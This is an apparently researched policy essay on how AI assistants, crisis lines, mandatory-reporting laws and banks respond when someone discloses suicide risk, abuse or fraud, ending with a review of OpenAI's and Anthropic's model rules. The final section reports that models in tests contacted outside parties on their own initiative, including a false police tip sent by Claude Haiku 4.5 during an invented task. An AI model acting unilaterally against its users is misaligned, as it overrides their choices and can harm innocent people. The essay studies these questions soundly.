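It is less clear whether people who keep quiet are in more danger than those who speak. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure* found that people who kept quiet tended to have few social contacts but less frequent suicidal thoughts and less severe distress. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, found that people in poorer health were more likely to withhold a threat, though only in the older sample.

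Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Shame in front of another person probably explains much of the gap, although suicidal thoughts can also fade within a day. An AI assistant may therefore hear of dangers that a counsellor never would. Encouraging the user to seek human help is also harder, because the user may have chosen the assistant precisely to avoid telling a person.

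### When encouragement becomes pressure

Nobody seems to have measured how many times an assistant can urge someone to seek help before they stop talking to it. In the Koko trial, a single extra attempt does not seem to have driven people away, at least within a day. The treatment group was about as likely as the control group to answer the later questions (42% and 41%), and users in both groups rated the app about equally well.

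Its designers corrected false beliefs about crisis lines but did not dispute what users believed about themselves. Many Koko users had said they ignored crisis services because they were not really in danger and could cope alone. The designers left that reason off the menu because they could not know whether a given user was wrong, and they thought contradicting her might make her feel dismissed.

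An assistant could follow the same principle over a longer conversation. If a man says he won't ring a helpline because he hates the phone, the assistant could respond to that reason by offering a text service. If he says he doesn't want to worry his mother, it might ask whether there is someone else he would be less reluctant to worry. Giving him the same number a third time ignores what he has said. It is also easy to stop reading a suggestion repeated as often as ChatGPT's was to Adam Raine.

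An assistant pressures a user most clearly when it makes the conversation conditional on his agreement, for example by refusing to talk about anything else until he contacts someone. He can escape this by closing the app, and then nobody is talking to him. The assistant should never hint that it will tell someone if he refuses, because in an ordinary chat the threat would be false.

Persistence is easier to justify when the danger is greater. If a user says he has just overdosed on pills, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance and keep saying so, even if it annoys him. At lower risk, it can drop the subject and return to it later. A user's denial doesn't always mean there is no risk. Among Koko users who said the app had wrongly flagged them and who answered the follow-up, 41% reported contacting a crisis service anyway.

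### What an assistant can copy from a counsellor

An assistant can ask direct questions, as 988 counsellors must. They ask whether the caller has thought about suicide in the past few days and, if there is any sign of self-harm, whether he has done anything to hurt himself today. An assistant can also help a user write a safety plan, put pills out of reach or word a message to a relative. It can do this at any hour without getting tired, and its provider can hold it to a single standard more easily than 988 can hold 200 centres to one.

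The assistant should also have an honest answer to a question that Trans Lifeline hears constantly: "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" It should explain that it cannot call anyone itself, that company staff may read the conversation, and when they would pass it on. Many providers would have to clarify their policies before their models could answer this way.

The choice of service also matters. In Koko's treatment group, 18.5% of those who replied had used a crisis text line and 5% a suicide hotline. People who are already typing, and who often say they just want to chat, will probably find it easier to message a counsellor than to call one. An assistant can offer to keep talking while they wait, so that they don't lose their only listener by accepting help.

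A typed conversation hides much of what a counsellor can hear, such as slurred speech, crying or another person in the room. Trans Lifeline's operators also draw on experiences they share with their callers, which an assistant could only pretend to have. A counsellor can also ask a supervisor for advice at any hour, arrange for a mobile crisis team, and check that responders reached the person. An AI provider that sent the police to suicidal users without similar safeguards would be copying only the most drastic part of a crisis line's work.

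Follow-up is the most useful feature a provider could add. Users could opt in to a message the next morning. For anyone at high risk, a call from a crisis line would be better, because the counsellor could try again or send a crisis team if the user did not answer.

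## Abuse: what mandatory reporting does to victims who confide

After Marta told an assistant that her husband had choked her, she could still decide what happened next. If she had told a doctor in one of many American states, the doctor might have had to report it. *Mandatory reporting* laws require certain people to inform the authorities when they learn of or suspect abuse, whether or not the victim agrees. American states began passing these laws in the 1960s to protect children, and many later extended the requirement to abuse of adults.

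### Who must report, and on what grounds

Every American state has a mandatory reporting law for child abuse. According to the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), about 46 states list the professions that must report, most often health workers, teachers, social workers and police officers. About 17 states require everyone to report, and anyone in any state may report voluntarily. The duty usually applies as soon as a person suspects or has reason to believe that someone has abused or neglected a child. This threshold is much lower than the one for a therapist's duty to protect.

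These lists do not include the staff of AI companies. The closest profession is computer technician, which six states list. In five of those, the rule concerns sexual images of children. But Texas requires everyone to report, so a reviewer who lives there and reads a child's account of a beating may already have a personal duty to call the authorities. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not require everyone to report.

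The rules for adults are narrower, because an adult can normally decide for herself whether to involve the police. Most states require health workers to report injuries from partner violence, and only four of those let the victim refuse (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019, *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*). Alabama has no reporting law for domestic violence. The rules for adults and children overlap when the adult is a parent, since most states count a child's exposure to violence at home as harm to the child. If Marta had a six-year-old son, a counsellor might have to report the choking to protect him, even with no duty to report it on her behalf.

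Norway's rule is broader but more flexible. Anyone who thinks severe or persistent partner violence will most likely happen must report it or prevent it in some other way. Getting a woman safely to her sister's house could therefore satisfy the law without a call to the police.

### A child who mentions it in passing

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a girl who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She mentions that her arm has been sore since the night before, and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper if she gets something wrong. She doesn't ask for help with that. Children often disclose abuse this way, a little at a time, or describe it as something that happened to a friend, and they may take it back afterwards.

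If the provider alerts a parent, the message will probably go to the girl's mother. She may know nothing and act at once when told, or she may already know, depend on the boyfriend's income, or be afraid of him. Even a mother who means well may ask him whether it is true. He then learns that the girl has talked, and he is alone with her before anyone from outside the home has seen her arm. The provider cannot tell from one sentence how the mother would respond.

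A teacher would be a better person to tell. The assistant could ask the girl what happened without suggesting an answer, tell her it was not her fault, and help her choose an adult at school. In most states, that adult would have to report what she said. Encouraging her to tell someone can therefore lead to a report without the provider contacting anyone, and the person who makes the report will have met her.

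Before an older child decides whether to go to hospital, an assistant should tell them that staff may have to notify child protection. Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, interviewed a 16-year-old who went to hospital after a sexual assault and learned only there that staff would do this. She said she probably would not have gone if she had known. Hiding the rule might get more children to hospital, but it would mislead them and give them reason not to trust the assistant again.

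### An adult who does not want a report

Suppose the provider works out Marta's address and sends the police. Her husband answers the door and soon realizes that somebody has told them about Sunday. If Marta denies what happened because he is standing behind her, the officers may leave. If they arrest him, he may be home the next day, angrier than before and certain that she talked.

In the study by Lippy and colleagues, one survivor said that her partner spent a night in jail and came home, and others said that police involvement had made their partners more violent. Some feared losing their home or the family's only income. Many mothers feared that child protection would take their children, and in some cases it did.

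Marta may know when her husband is at work, whether he reads her phone, and what he did the last time someone intervened. The provider knows none of this unless she tells it. It can help her use what she knows, for example by asking when it would be safe to ring a domestic-violence line and whether he could find the conversation. It should send help against her wishes only in extreme cases, such as when she writes that he is breaking down the door and then stops replying.

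### What survivors say about reporting laws

Over six weeks in 2015, Lippy and colleagues surveyed people waiting to chat with an advocate at the American National Domestic Violence Hotline. Of the 2,462 adult survivors in their sample, 35% had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report what they said. Among the 718 who described whom they had avoided, 29% named a relative or friend, 27.5% named a health or mental health professional, and 19% said they had turned to nobody.

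Most friends and relatives have no legal duty to report abuse, except in the states that require everyone to report child abuse. Some survivors probably avoided confiding in friends or relatives because of a reporting duty those people did not have.

About 15% of the survivors had asked for help from someone who warned them that they might have to report, and 61% of those said the warning changed what they shared. Of the people who changed what they said, about a third left things out or misdescribed them, and nearly a quarter stopped seeking help. A few, 2.5%, decided to tell everything so that the person would report it. Lippy and colleagues suggest that domestic-violence services reconsider such warnings. Changing the rule where possible would be better than keeping victims ignorant of it. A provider that does not intend to report partner violence against adults could promise not to, and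 its assistant could then reassure Marta truthfully.

The three studies that asked survivors what happened after a report disagree:

| Study | People with experience of a report | How the researchers found them | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippy and colleagues | 168 in the United States | Waiting for a hotline chat | 17% | 63% |
| Vølstad and colleagues | 39 in Norway | Through shelters, police and treatment services | 64% | 13% disagreed that they were better off |
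| A Kentucky study that Vølstad and colleagues cite | 24 in Kentucky | Not stated | 75% | One person |

The American result is weaker than it first appeared. The article said it was based on 2,322 people, but a later correction reduced that number to 168. People who contact a hotline are probably still in trouble, so the survey would tend to miss anyone whom a report had rescued. Only about 40% of the people invited took part. Lippy and colleagues say that they had seen the harm of state intervention and wanted to change the system, though they also describe steps to keep this from distorting their analysis.

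The Norwegian study, *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar, 2025), has the opposite bias because it recruited victims through the services that had helped them, and 95% were no longer in a violent relationship. Even so, 42% of those who had experienced a report said it had some bad consequences for them. Victims described continued threats, fear of not being believed, and safety measures that disrupted their lives. Others said the violence had stopped, or that the process had made them see how serious it was.

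Consent may explain much of the difference. Of the 39 Norwegians, 33 had agreed to at least one report; for the other six, every report was made without their consent. Nearly 70% said the recipient of the report had followed it up thoroughly. Lippy and colleagues did not ask about consent, but their respondents often described a process they had not wanted and could not stop. These studies therefore support helping a victim make a report far more than they support reporting against her will, and they provide little support for reporting by a technology company that can't follow up at all.

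Reporting can also deter other victims from confiding. If a provider reported every account of partner violence and 35% of victims stopped confiding as a result, reporting would have to help a share of the remaining users over one and a half times as large as the share encouragement helps, in order to help as many people overall. The share who stop confiding could be smaller than 35%, because survivors who avoided one person often told another, but it could also be larger. In another Kentucky study, which Vølstad and colleagues summarise, about 64% of 388 women's-shelter clients and other shelter users said that knowing about mandatory reporting would have made them less likely to seek help from a doctor or nurse, and 39% said the same about a domestic-violence programme.

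### Whether the laws protect children

The case for reporting abuse without the victim's request is stronger when the victim is a child. A child cannot move out, may not know that other families are different, and depends on the abuser for food. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, a trial of training for nursery staff, cites American figures in which 47% of confirmed victims were aged five or under and nearly three-quarters of the children who died were under three. A law that required these children to ask for a report would protect almost none of them.

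Very young children can't tell a chatbot that they are in danger, so a provider will usually learn of it from an adult, such as a mother who writes that she is afraid she will shake her baby. Reporting every such message might save some babies, but it could also stop exhausted parents from asking anyone how to calm down. The assistant should tell her to put the baby in his cot, leave the room and ring someone who can come over. If she writes that she has already shaken him, he needs a doctor at once, and the case for escalation is far stronger.

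It is hard to say whether mandatory reporting works, even when it applies to professionals. McTavish, Kimber and colleagues looked for studies of its effectiveness in 2017 and found none. Their paper, *Mandated reporters’ experiences with reporting child maltreatment*, instead combined 42 interview-based studies of 1,088 people in 12 countries who had a duty to report. Negative experiences appeared in 73% of the articles and positive ones in 14%. The worst included the deaths of children after the authorities had removed them from their families.

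Those are percentages of articles, not of reports, so they do not mean that 73% of reports went badly. A social worker is more likely to describe a disaster at length than a routine visit that helped, and many of the children who benefited would never have told her so. The synthesis shows that reports can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

Children are largely missing from this research. A later synthesis, *Children’s and caregivers’ perspectives about mandatory reporting of child maltreatment* (McTavish, Kimber and colleagues, 2019), drew on the views of 821 caregivers, 50 adults abused in childhood, and only 28 children. Fear of being reported was common, and some caregivers avoided services because of it. Most of the caregivers were mothers, many of whom used drugs or had violent partners. A mother who fears losing her child may want something different from what the child needs.

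Shaw and colleagues analysed interviews with 21 people who had been sexually assaulted between the ages of 12 and 17, a group closer to the young people who might confide in a chatbot. Mandatory reporting was the main reason nine of them had not sought formal help and a further reason for seven. Two more sought help but would not have if they had understood the rule. Participants feared the police, their parents' reactions and, above all, losing control of what happened next. One had nearly told a school social worker she liked. She said that if she had been free to choose, she would probably have gone to the police or the hospital anyway.

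Her answer is a good argument for encouragement, but it comes from a small group of volunteers in one state, some recalling events from decades earlier. People who believed a report had saved them might also have been less interested in a study of the rule's effects.

Requiring more people to report does not seem to find more abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) examined records of 204,414 American children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. States that required everyone to report had no higher rate of reports or of confirmed abuse than states that required only some professions to. In the universal states, ordinary people made more of the reports, and investigators were less likely to confirm a report. This difference in confirmation was nearly twice as large for reports by ordinary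 people as for those by professionals.

The comparison covers a single year, and the two groups of states may differ in other ways. Investigators may also fail to confirm abuse that happened. Still, Child Trends, an American research organisation, found in 2019 data that reporting policies did not make neglect reports more accurate either. Investigators confirmed only 17% of all child abuse reports in 2020, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*. A reviewer at an AI company cannot see the child or the home, so her reports would probably resemble a neighbour's more than a paediatrician's.

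### Images must be reported, but words need not be

American law does require technology companies to report one kind of abuse. A provider that learns of child sexual abuse material (sexual images or videos of children) on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but the law does not require the provider to look for it. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

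OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, containing 126,226 pieces of content. That was 69% more than the 75,027 reports it made in the same period a year earlier. Neither figure is the number of children or offenders, because OpenAI may report the same user or image several times and counts each follow-up as a new report. It sends follow-ups about the worst cases, including those in which someone is still abusing a child.

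More reports do not necessarily protect more children. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University found in 2024 that police received more reports from companies than they could handle and struggled to tell which would lead to a child in danger. Many companies left out details that would have helped. Police might also need a warrant to look at a file that nobody at the company had opened. Reports based on a child's passing remark would be even harder to sort than reports based on images.

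The law mostly does not cover such remarks. Since 2024, it has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity, so a girl's account of a man pressing her for photographs might trigger the duty to report, but her account of a beating at home would not. OpenAI also says it reports "child endangerment", which could include a beating, but it does not explain whether a child's own words are enough for a report.

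The system also isn't designed for victims who are the users. A boy who wants the assistant to believe him might upload a picture that an adult forced him to take. The company would have to report the image, and its report might list him as the user responsible for it. He needs a reply that treats him as a victim, and the report should make clear why he sent the picture.

### How chatbots answer a disclosure of abuse

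The filters that companies place around their models are not designed to detect abused children. Egal and Taskin examined 17 safety classifications, the lists of categories that developers use to filter conversations, test models or set rules for users. Of the 144 categories they could reliably code, 104 described what a model must not produce, 25 described what a user might be trying to do, and 15 concerned the user's own situation. No category was for a user being hurt by another person. One children's benchmark has a category for harm and neglect at home, but that category governs what the model may say about the subject.

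In an August 2026 test, six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each received five invented messages from children. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend, such as what happened to a girl's arm. The chatbots did best when a child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused to help hide it. When a child mentioned violence and then took it back, three accepted the retraction. The chatbots did worst when a child mentioned her own distress or injury in passing, which is how children most often disclose.

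This was a small test. The same two researchers wrote the messages and scored the replies, and they initially disagreed about all six replies concerning the friend. They tested a lightweight version of Gemini and did not test Claude. But a failure in all 30 replies is hard to put down to chance. It should also be fairly easy to correct, because an AI can ask a child what happened without any new power to contact anyone.

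Models have more success with explicit statements. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested six older models on statements that therapists had written to signal unmistakable danger, including partner violence and inappropriate behaviour towards children. In one, a woman says her husband told her she was overreacting to her bruises. Claude 3.7 named the danger in every scored reply, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so in fewer than half. ChatGPT always expressed sympathy, but sympathy alone would not change Marta's situation. Few of the models consistently gave practical help or invited the user to say more. Each model received only one message at a time, so the study did not test whether a model would return to the subject later.

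*CAREBench* (2026), a broader test of child safety that covers grooming and emotional manipulation, found gaps in every leading model it examined.

### Should AI companies have to report abuse?

Lawmakers have concentrated on dangers other than abuse. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a survey of American chatbot bills, lists main types of duty that include telling users they are talking to an AI, checking their ages, preventing harmful content and protecting data, but not reporting abuse. A Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, would require companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions". The California Assembly's analysis defines these as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, an intent that the girl with the sore arm has not expressed.

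The best argument for a duty to report is that a teacher who heard her remark would have one. It seems odd that she would lose this protection by telling a machine, particularly if she chose the machine because she was afraid to tell a teacher. But the teacher can look at her arm, knows her name, and will see her again tomorrow. A company would have to find her first, and its software would also flag thousands of children who wrote that their father had shouted at them. As Egal and Taskin point out, child-protection services already receive too many referrals, and the families these services help least would bear much of the burden.

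A narrower duty would be easier to defend. It could apply once a trained reviewer has read a child's account of serious and continuing violence or sexual abuse, and the company has enough information to find the child. The report should go to child protection, which can visit the school before anyone speaks to the parents. It should include the child's exact words and the chatbot's replies, so that investigators can see whether the chatbot suggested any of the details. If a child's remark doesn't meet this threshold, the assistant should ask what happened and help the child reach a trusted adult. Companies should have to test whether their models can do that before any law requires them to report what children say.

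## Fraud: how banks act when a customer is being deceived

In a hypothetical case, Alan, a 71-year-old retired engineer, asks an AI assistant to help him move $20,000 out of his savings. The money is for Elena, whom he met online five months ago and has never seen in person. She says she has found an investment that will pay for their life together. She has asked him to tell nobody, and to say he is buying a new kitchen if anyone at the bank asks. The assistant warns him that this looks like a scam. Alan replies that he talks to Elena every day and knows her better than a computer does.

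Nobody's life seems to be at risk, Alan is competent, and the savings are his. Marta knew what her husband was, but Alan does not believe he is in danger, so he has no use for a helpline.

The firm that holds his savings will also see the payment, and it has a fourth option besides escalation, encouragement and silence. It can *delay* the payment for a limited time while somebody checks the story and talks to him. Swindlers rely on hurry and isolation, and a delay gives other people a chance to reach him.

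### American brokers: a hold and a phone call

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* (Rule 4512) requires a broker to tell a new customer in writing that it may get in touch with a trusted contact, and to make a reasonable effort to get that person's name. The contact has no power over the account.

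FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) reports that 42% of investors say they have named a trusted contact. Of those who have not, 81% do not remember being asked, and 49% would be willing to name one. These answers support asking every ChatGPT user to name a contact. Consent also depends on what customers are told when they sign up. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, noted that some brokers had not explained when they might call the contact.

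Suppose Alan's broker has his daughter's name on file. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* (Rule 2165) covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who seem unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment. If the broker reasonably believes that someone is exploiting Alan financially, or will try to, it may hold the payment, but it must immediately begin an internal review. Within two business days, it must tell his daughter and anyone with authority over the account that it has held the payment and why. It may leave out anyone it suspects of taking part, such as a controlling relative who insisted on being named.

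The hold expires after 15 business days. The broker can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court. A hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks.

Alan can argue with the broker, but the rule gives him no way to appeal. A regulator or a court can end the hold early. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, a North Carolina law for banks adds a safeguard by requiring the bank to release the money if it reviews the case and finds exploitation unlikely.

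Rule 2165 protects brokers from certain FINRA disciplinary charges if they hold a transaction, but it does not require them to hold one. About half the states have similar laws for banks, and a few require holds in some circumstances, according to the FTC's *Financial Institution Transaction Holds*.

In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a new Rule 2166, which would let brokers delay a suspicious payment by a customer of any age for up to ten business days. It also asked to extend the longest hold for older and impaired customers to 145 business days (29 weeks). The commission does not seem to have decided yet.

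### British banks: a call to the police

British branch staff can call the police while the customer is still at the counter. According to Surrey Police, staff learn under the Banking Protocol to notice when a customer may be under pressure or a criminal has coached them in what to say. Officers then come to the branch to speak to the customer. A bank asks customers who pay by phone or online to visit a branch first. If they can't, perhaps because of a disability, officers may visit them at home, according to Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud*.

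The scheme itself includes no formal hold on payments, and a customer who objects has to convince the officer. Since October 2024, British law has separately let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work. When the roofers demanded £15,000 more, the customers came back to the branch. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both men.

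Such arrests are unusual. In 2025, staff made 12,034 emergency calls, which led to 136 arrests, or about one for every 88 calls. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving customers £58.8 million that year, roughly £4,900 per call. So in most cases officers probably help mainly by persuading the customer, as they would have to do with Alan, whose swindler may be on another continent.

The industry estimated the savings itself, and some customers may have sent the money later by another route. The savings are also small compared with the £1.28 billion that criminals stole through payment fraud in 2025. A scheme that works at bank counters can do little about payments that people make on their phones.

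### How well holds, training and warnings work

The best evidence comes from a natural experiment. In 2016, NASAA adopted a model law that let brokers and investment advisers call a trusted contact and hold suspicious payments, and 30 states had adopted similar provisions by 2020. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compared states before and after they adopted these provisions with states that had not yet done so. It also checked for the statistical flaw that may distort Edwards's estimate for therapists and homicide.

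Financial firms' reports of elder financial abuse fell by 15% of their average level, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published version. Financial crimes against older people also fell in police data, which a change in brokers' reporting would not explain. On its own, the fall in firms' reports could mean only that a call to a relative had cleared up more false alarms. Complaints against advisers did not rise.

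Some of the fall may have come from deterrence. A nephew may decide not to steal from his aunt if he learns that her broker can now phone her sister, but a stranger like Elena has probably never heard of the law. In a sample of American cases that Carlin and colleagues cite, relatives were suspects in 36% and strangers in 51%. Still, the laws had their largest effect where older people were socially isolated, and isolated people are the least likely to have anyone else who would notice a fraud like Elena's.

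Before these laws, firms already had to report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, but this did little to limit losses because the money was hard to recover by the time anyone investigated. Being able to pause the payment and call someone seems to have mattered more. The head of Alabama's securities division said that nine out of ten cases there involved a call to the trusted contact, with a hold as the last resort.

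Banks' own opinions are more mixed. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association, surveyed banks in 2024 (*State Hold Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Survey Report*, 2025). Only 42 had used a state hold law. Of those, 43% (about 18 banks) said it had helped prevent exploitation, and 52% wanted longer holds. Two per cent, probably one bank, reported that a customer had challenged a hold in court. American Banker's *Banks say hold laws are helping stop elder financial abuse* reported that customers were as angry when a bank failed to stop a loss as when it held their money.

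Training seems to help staff notice fraud. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, tried its BankSafe course at 82 banks and credit unions in 2018, and researchers from Virginia Tech compared trained staff with a control group for six months. Trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the others, according to AARP. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* found that they also reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate. A few large cases could have skewed the 12-to-one ratio in savings, since the trained group saved nearly $1 million in all and one blocked transfer of $100,000 would account for a tenth of that. The savings also leave out the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments staff questioned.

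Many people go ahead despite a warning. AARP, citing studies from 2019, reported that victims avoided losing money more than half the time when a third party intervened, which leaves a large minority who may have paid anyway. The studies covered intervention in general, so it could work much less often for someone as committed as Alan.

Automatic warnings are harder to judge. Cases in which British customers were tricked into authorising a payment fell by 20% in 2024, and UK Finance partly credited messages inside banking apps, according to TechRound. In 2025, losses to criminals who impersonate banks or the police fell to a record low, while losses to romance, investment and shopping scams reached record highs. A pop-up may well stop someone ten minutes into a call with a fake police officer but do little for someone five months into a romance scam. Criminals may also have moved to the scams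 that still worked.

### What the assistant knows and the bank does not

The bank sees a longtime customer paying for a kitchen. The assistant has read about Elena, the secrecy and the invented kitchen. It has much better evidence of fraud than the bank, but no way to stop the payment. If it refuses to help with the form, Alan can fill it in himself.

The AI should certainly refuse to write the story about the kitchen, because that lie is meant to get past the people who can delay the payment. It could then ask him to tell the bank the truth, or to wait two days before paying. If Elena is real, waiting two days should do him little harm, and he may learn something from her reaction to the delay. He could also check whether the investment firm is on a regulator's register, and call it on the number listed there instead of one she has given him.

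A good test of an assistant would have a user like Alan describe the swindle as a romance, reject the first warning and keep asking for help over many messages. It would record whether the assistant eventually fills in the form, since a model can correctly identify a scam and still help with it. An assistant's caution about fraud may weaken over a long conversation, as ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal users have.

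An AI agent that controls a payment is in the bank's position. If Alan has authorised one to pay his bills, it can wait before sending $20,000 to a stranger. The fairest arrangement would be one he chose beforehand, such as a two-day delay on any large payment to a new recipient. Switching the delay off should also take two days, since otherwise Elena could talk him through it in a minute. This arrangement would be a mild Ulysses contract. He could still pay by hand through his bank, so the agent's delay protects him only if he doesn't do that or if the bank has its own delay.

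### Is it not his money?

Financial Planning's *As elder fraud explodes, banks beat back duty to call cops* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required banks to hold suspicious transactions for three days. He told lawmakers the bill could delay legitimate payments and undermine older people's independence. A bank may not stop adults, for their own good, from giving their savings to a church or an ungrateful son.

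John Stuart Mill defended that freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), but he thought a bystander could pull back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. This would not really infringe the person's liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, Alan wants a life with Elena, but the Elena he knows does not exist, so stopping the transfer overrides his instruction without preventing anything he is trying to achieve.

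But Mill thought that when a danger was uncertain, others were normally entitled only to warn the person. Alan has been warned, and he understood the warning and disagreed with it. If a bank could overrule every customer whose beliefs it considered false, customers would lose most of their right to spend their own money.

A short delay fits both halves of Mill's argument. FINRA says the purpose of its proposed "speed bump" is to reach the customer away from the swindler's influence and persuade him to recognise the fraud. He can still pay when it ends, unless a regulator or court has extended it. A 29-week hold on a competent customer is much harder to defend, because the broker is no longer giving him time to think but waiting for an overworked agency to answer. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reported that Chris Iacovella, who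 heads the American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. Rule 2165 also treats a shrewd woman of 66 as needing more protection than a gullible man of 40, so a brief delay for everyone would be fairer.

The cost of a delay depends on what the payment is for. Suppose a hold persuades half of real victims to keep their $20,000 and costs a customer who isn't being deceived $100 in inconvenience. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1%. If the payment is a deposit on a house and the delay would cost the buyer $5,000, the chance has to be above a third. These figures are invented, but they suggest that banks should be quick to pause an investment but should need stronger evidence of fraud before pausing a house purchase.

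A fraud against Alan can also harm others. British banks now have to refund many victims, and in the first year of those rules they returned 88% of the losses covered. A bank that will have to pay for a customer's mistake can fairly ask questions first. Stolen money also finances gangs that go on to rob other people.

### Telling someone without his consent

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for American brokers, opposed requiring brokers to notify the customer's trusted contact whenever they delay a payment under the new rule. It wanted notification to be optional if the customer is not vulnerable, since talking only to the customer resolves many cases. That seems right even when the customer chose the contact, because a man of 40 who named his brother in case of illness may not have expected his brother to hear about Elena.

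An AI company has an even weaker case than a bank for telling someone. Cheon and colleagues would limit police referrals to threats to life or physical safety, which would exclude the loss of Alan's savings. That loss is still serious, because at 71 he has no time to earn the money back, and many people would rather break a leg than lose their savings. A stronger reason against calling is that a call from the company would probably achieve less than a call from the bank. Alan's daughter can't stop the payment either, and the company can't verify who she is or whether she wants the money herself.

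Telling Alan's daughter would also damage trust more. A bank known for asking awkward questions would still see the transfer, because that doesn't depend on Alan confiding in anyone. The assistant, however, knows about Elena only because Alan mentioned her. If he had expected it to call his daughter, he would have done as Elena asked and told nobody.

The company could ask for consent in advance. OpenAI, for example, could let users extend Trusted Contact to suspected fraud. The company could also report Elena instead of Alan. If he pastes in the account number she gave him, a trained reviewer could send it to the bank that holds the account, without identifying him. That bank could check the account against other complaints, which might stop the next victim's payment even if Alan's goes through.

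If Alan writes that Elena has threatened to send his photographs to his family and that he would rather die than let them see, his life may be in danger as well as his money. The assistant should treat him as it would any other user who may be suicidal.

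## What AI models are told to do when they find a danger, and what they did in tests

An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser. The agent that pays Alan's bills could also write to his daughter or the police, and its provider might find out only afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models to follow. Both companies tell their models not to report people on their own initiative, but models have done so in tests.

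### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules, which only OpenAI can set and nobody else can override, rank highest. Developers who build products on the model rank below OpenAI, and users rank below developers.

In the October edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised ChatGPT's users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It told models to do nothing when two root rules conflict, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes another rule, which forbids a model to pursue goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". A model that finds evidence of a crime should refuse to help with the crime and take no other action. Under these rules, an assistant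 can give Marta the number of a domestic-violence line, but it can't email her sister unless Marta asks.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One of them, minimising harm, means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value covers harm an agent causes by sending the police to the wrong house, but it doesn't clearly require the agent to stop harm that someone else is about to cause. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which could favour giving a warning.

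Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in practice. A few changes still matter for an agent that learns of a danger:

- OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.
- In explaining what root rules are for, OpenAI puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.
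- A model must treat its side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary.
- A model may not get round a restriction by delegating or by acting indirectly.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police during an invented task illustrates the need for the rule on simulations.

OpenAI's main reason for restraint is respect for the user's choices. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it argues that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and let them decide. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, which often include emergencies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new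 examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude a clearer duty to the person in the conversation. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it talks about, but when someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information. If a woman tells an airline's Claude-based booking assistant that she has swallowed a bottle of pills, it should tell her to call an ambulance, even if the airline has told it to discuss only flights.

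Anthropic also discusses an agent that discovers, in the middle of a task, that the business it is working for is running a fraud that will hurt thousands of people. It gives four reasons why the agent should hesitate to act alone:

1. The agent sees only part of the situation. There may be an innocent explanation, or an investigation may already be under way.
2. It often can't check the evidence, take time to think or ask a colleague, and somebody may have faked the evidence to provoke it.
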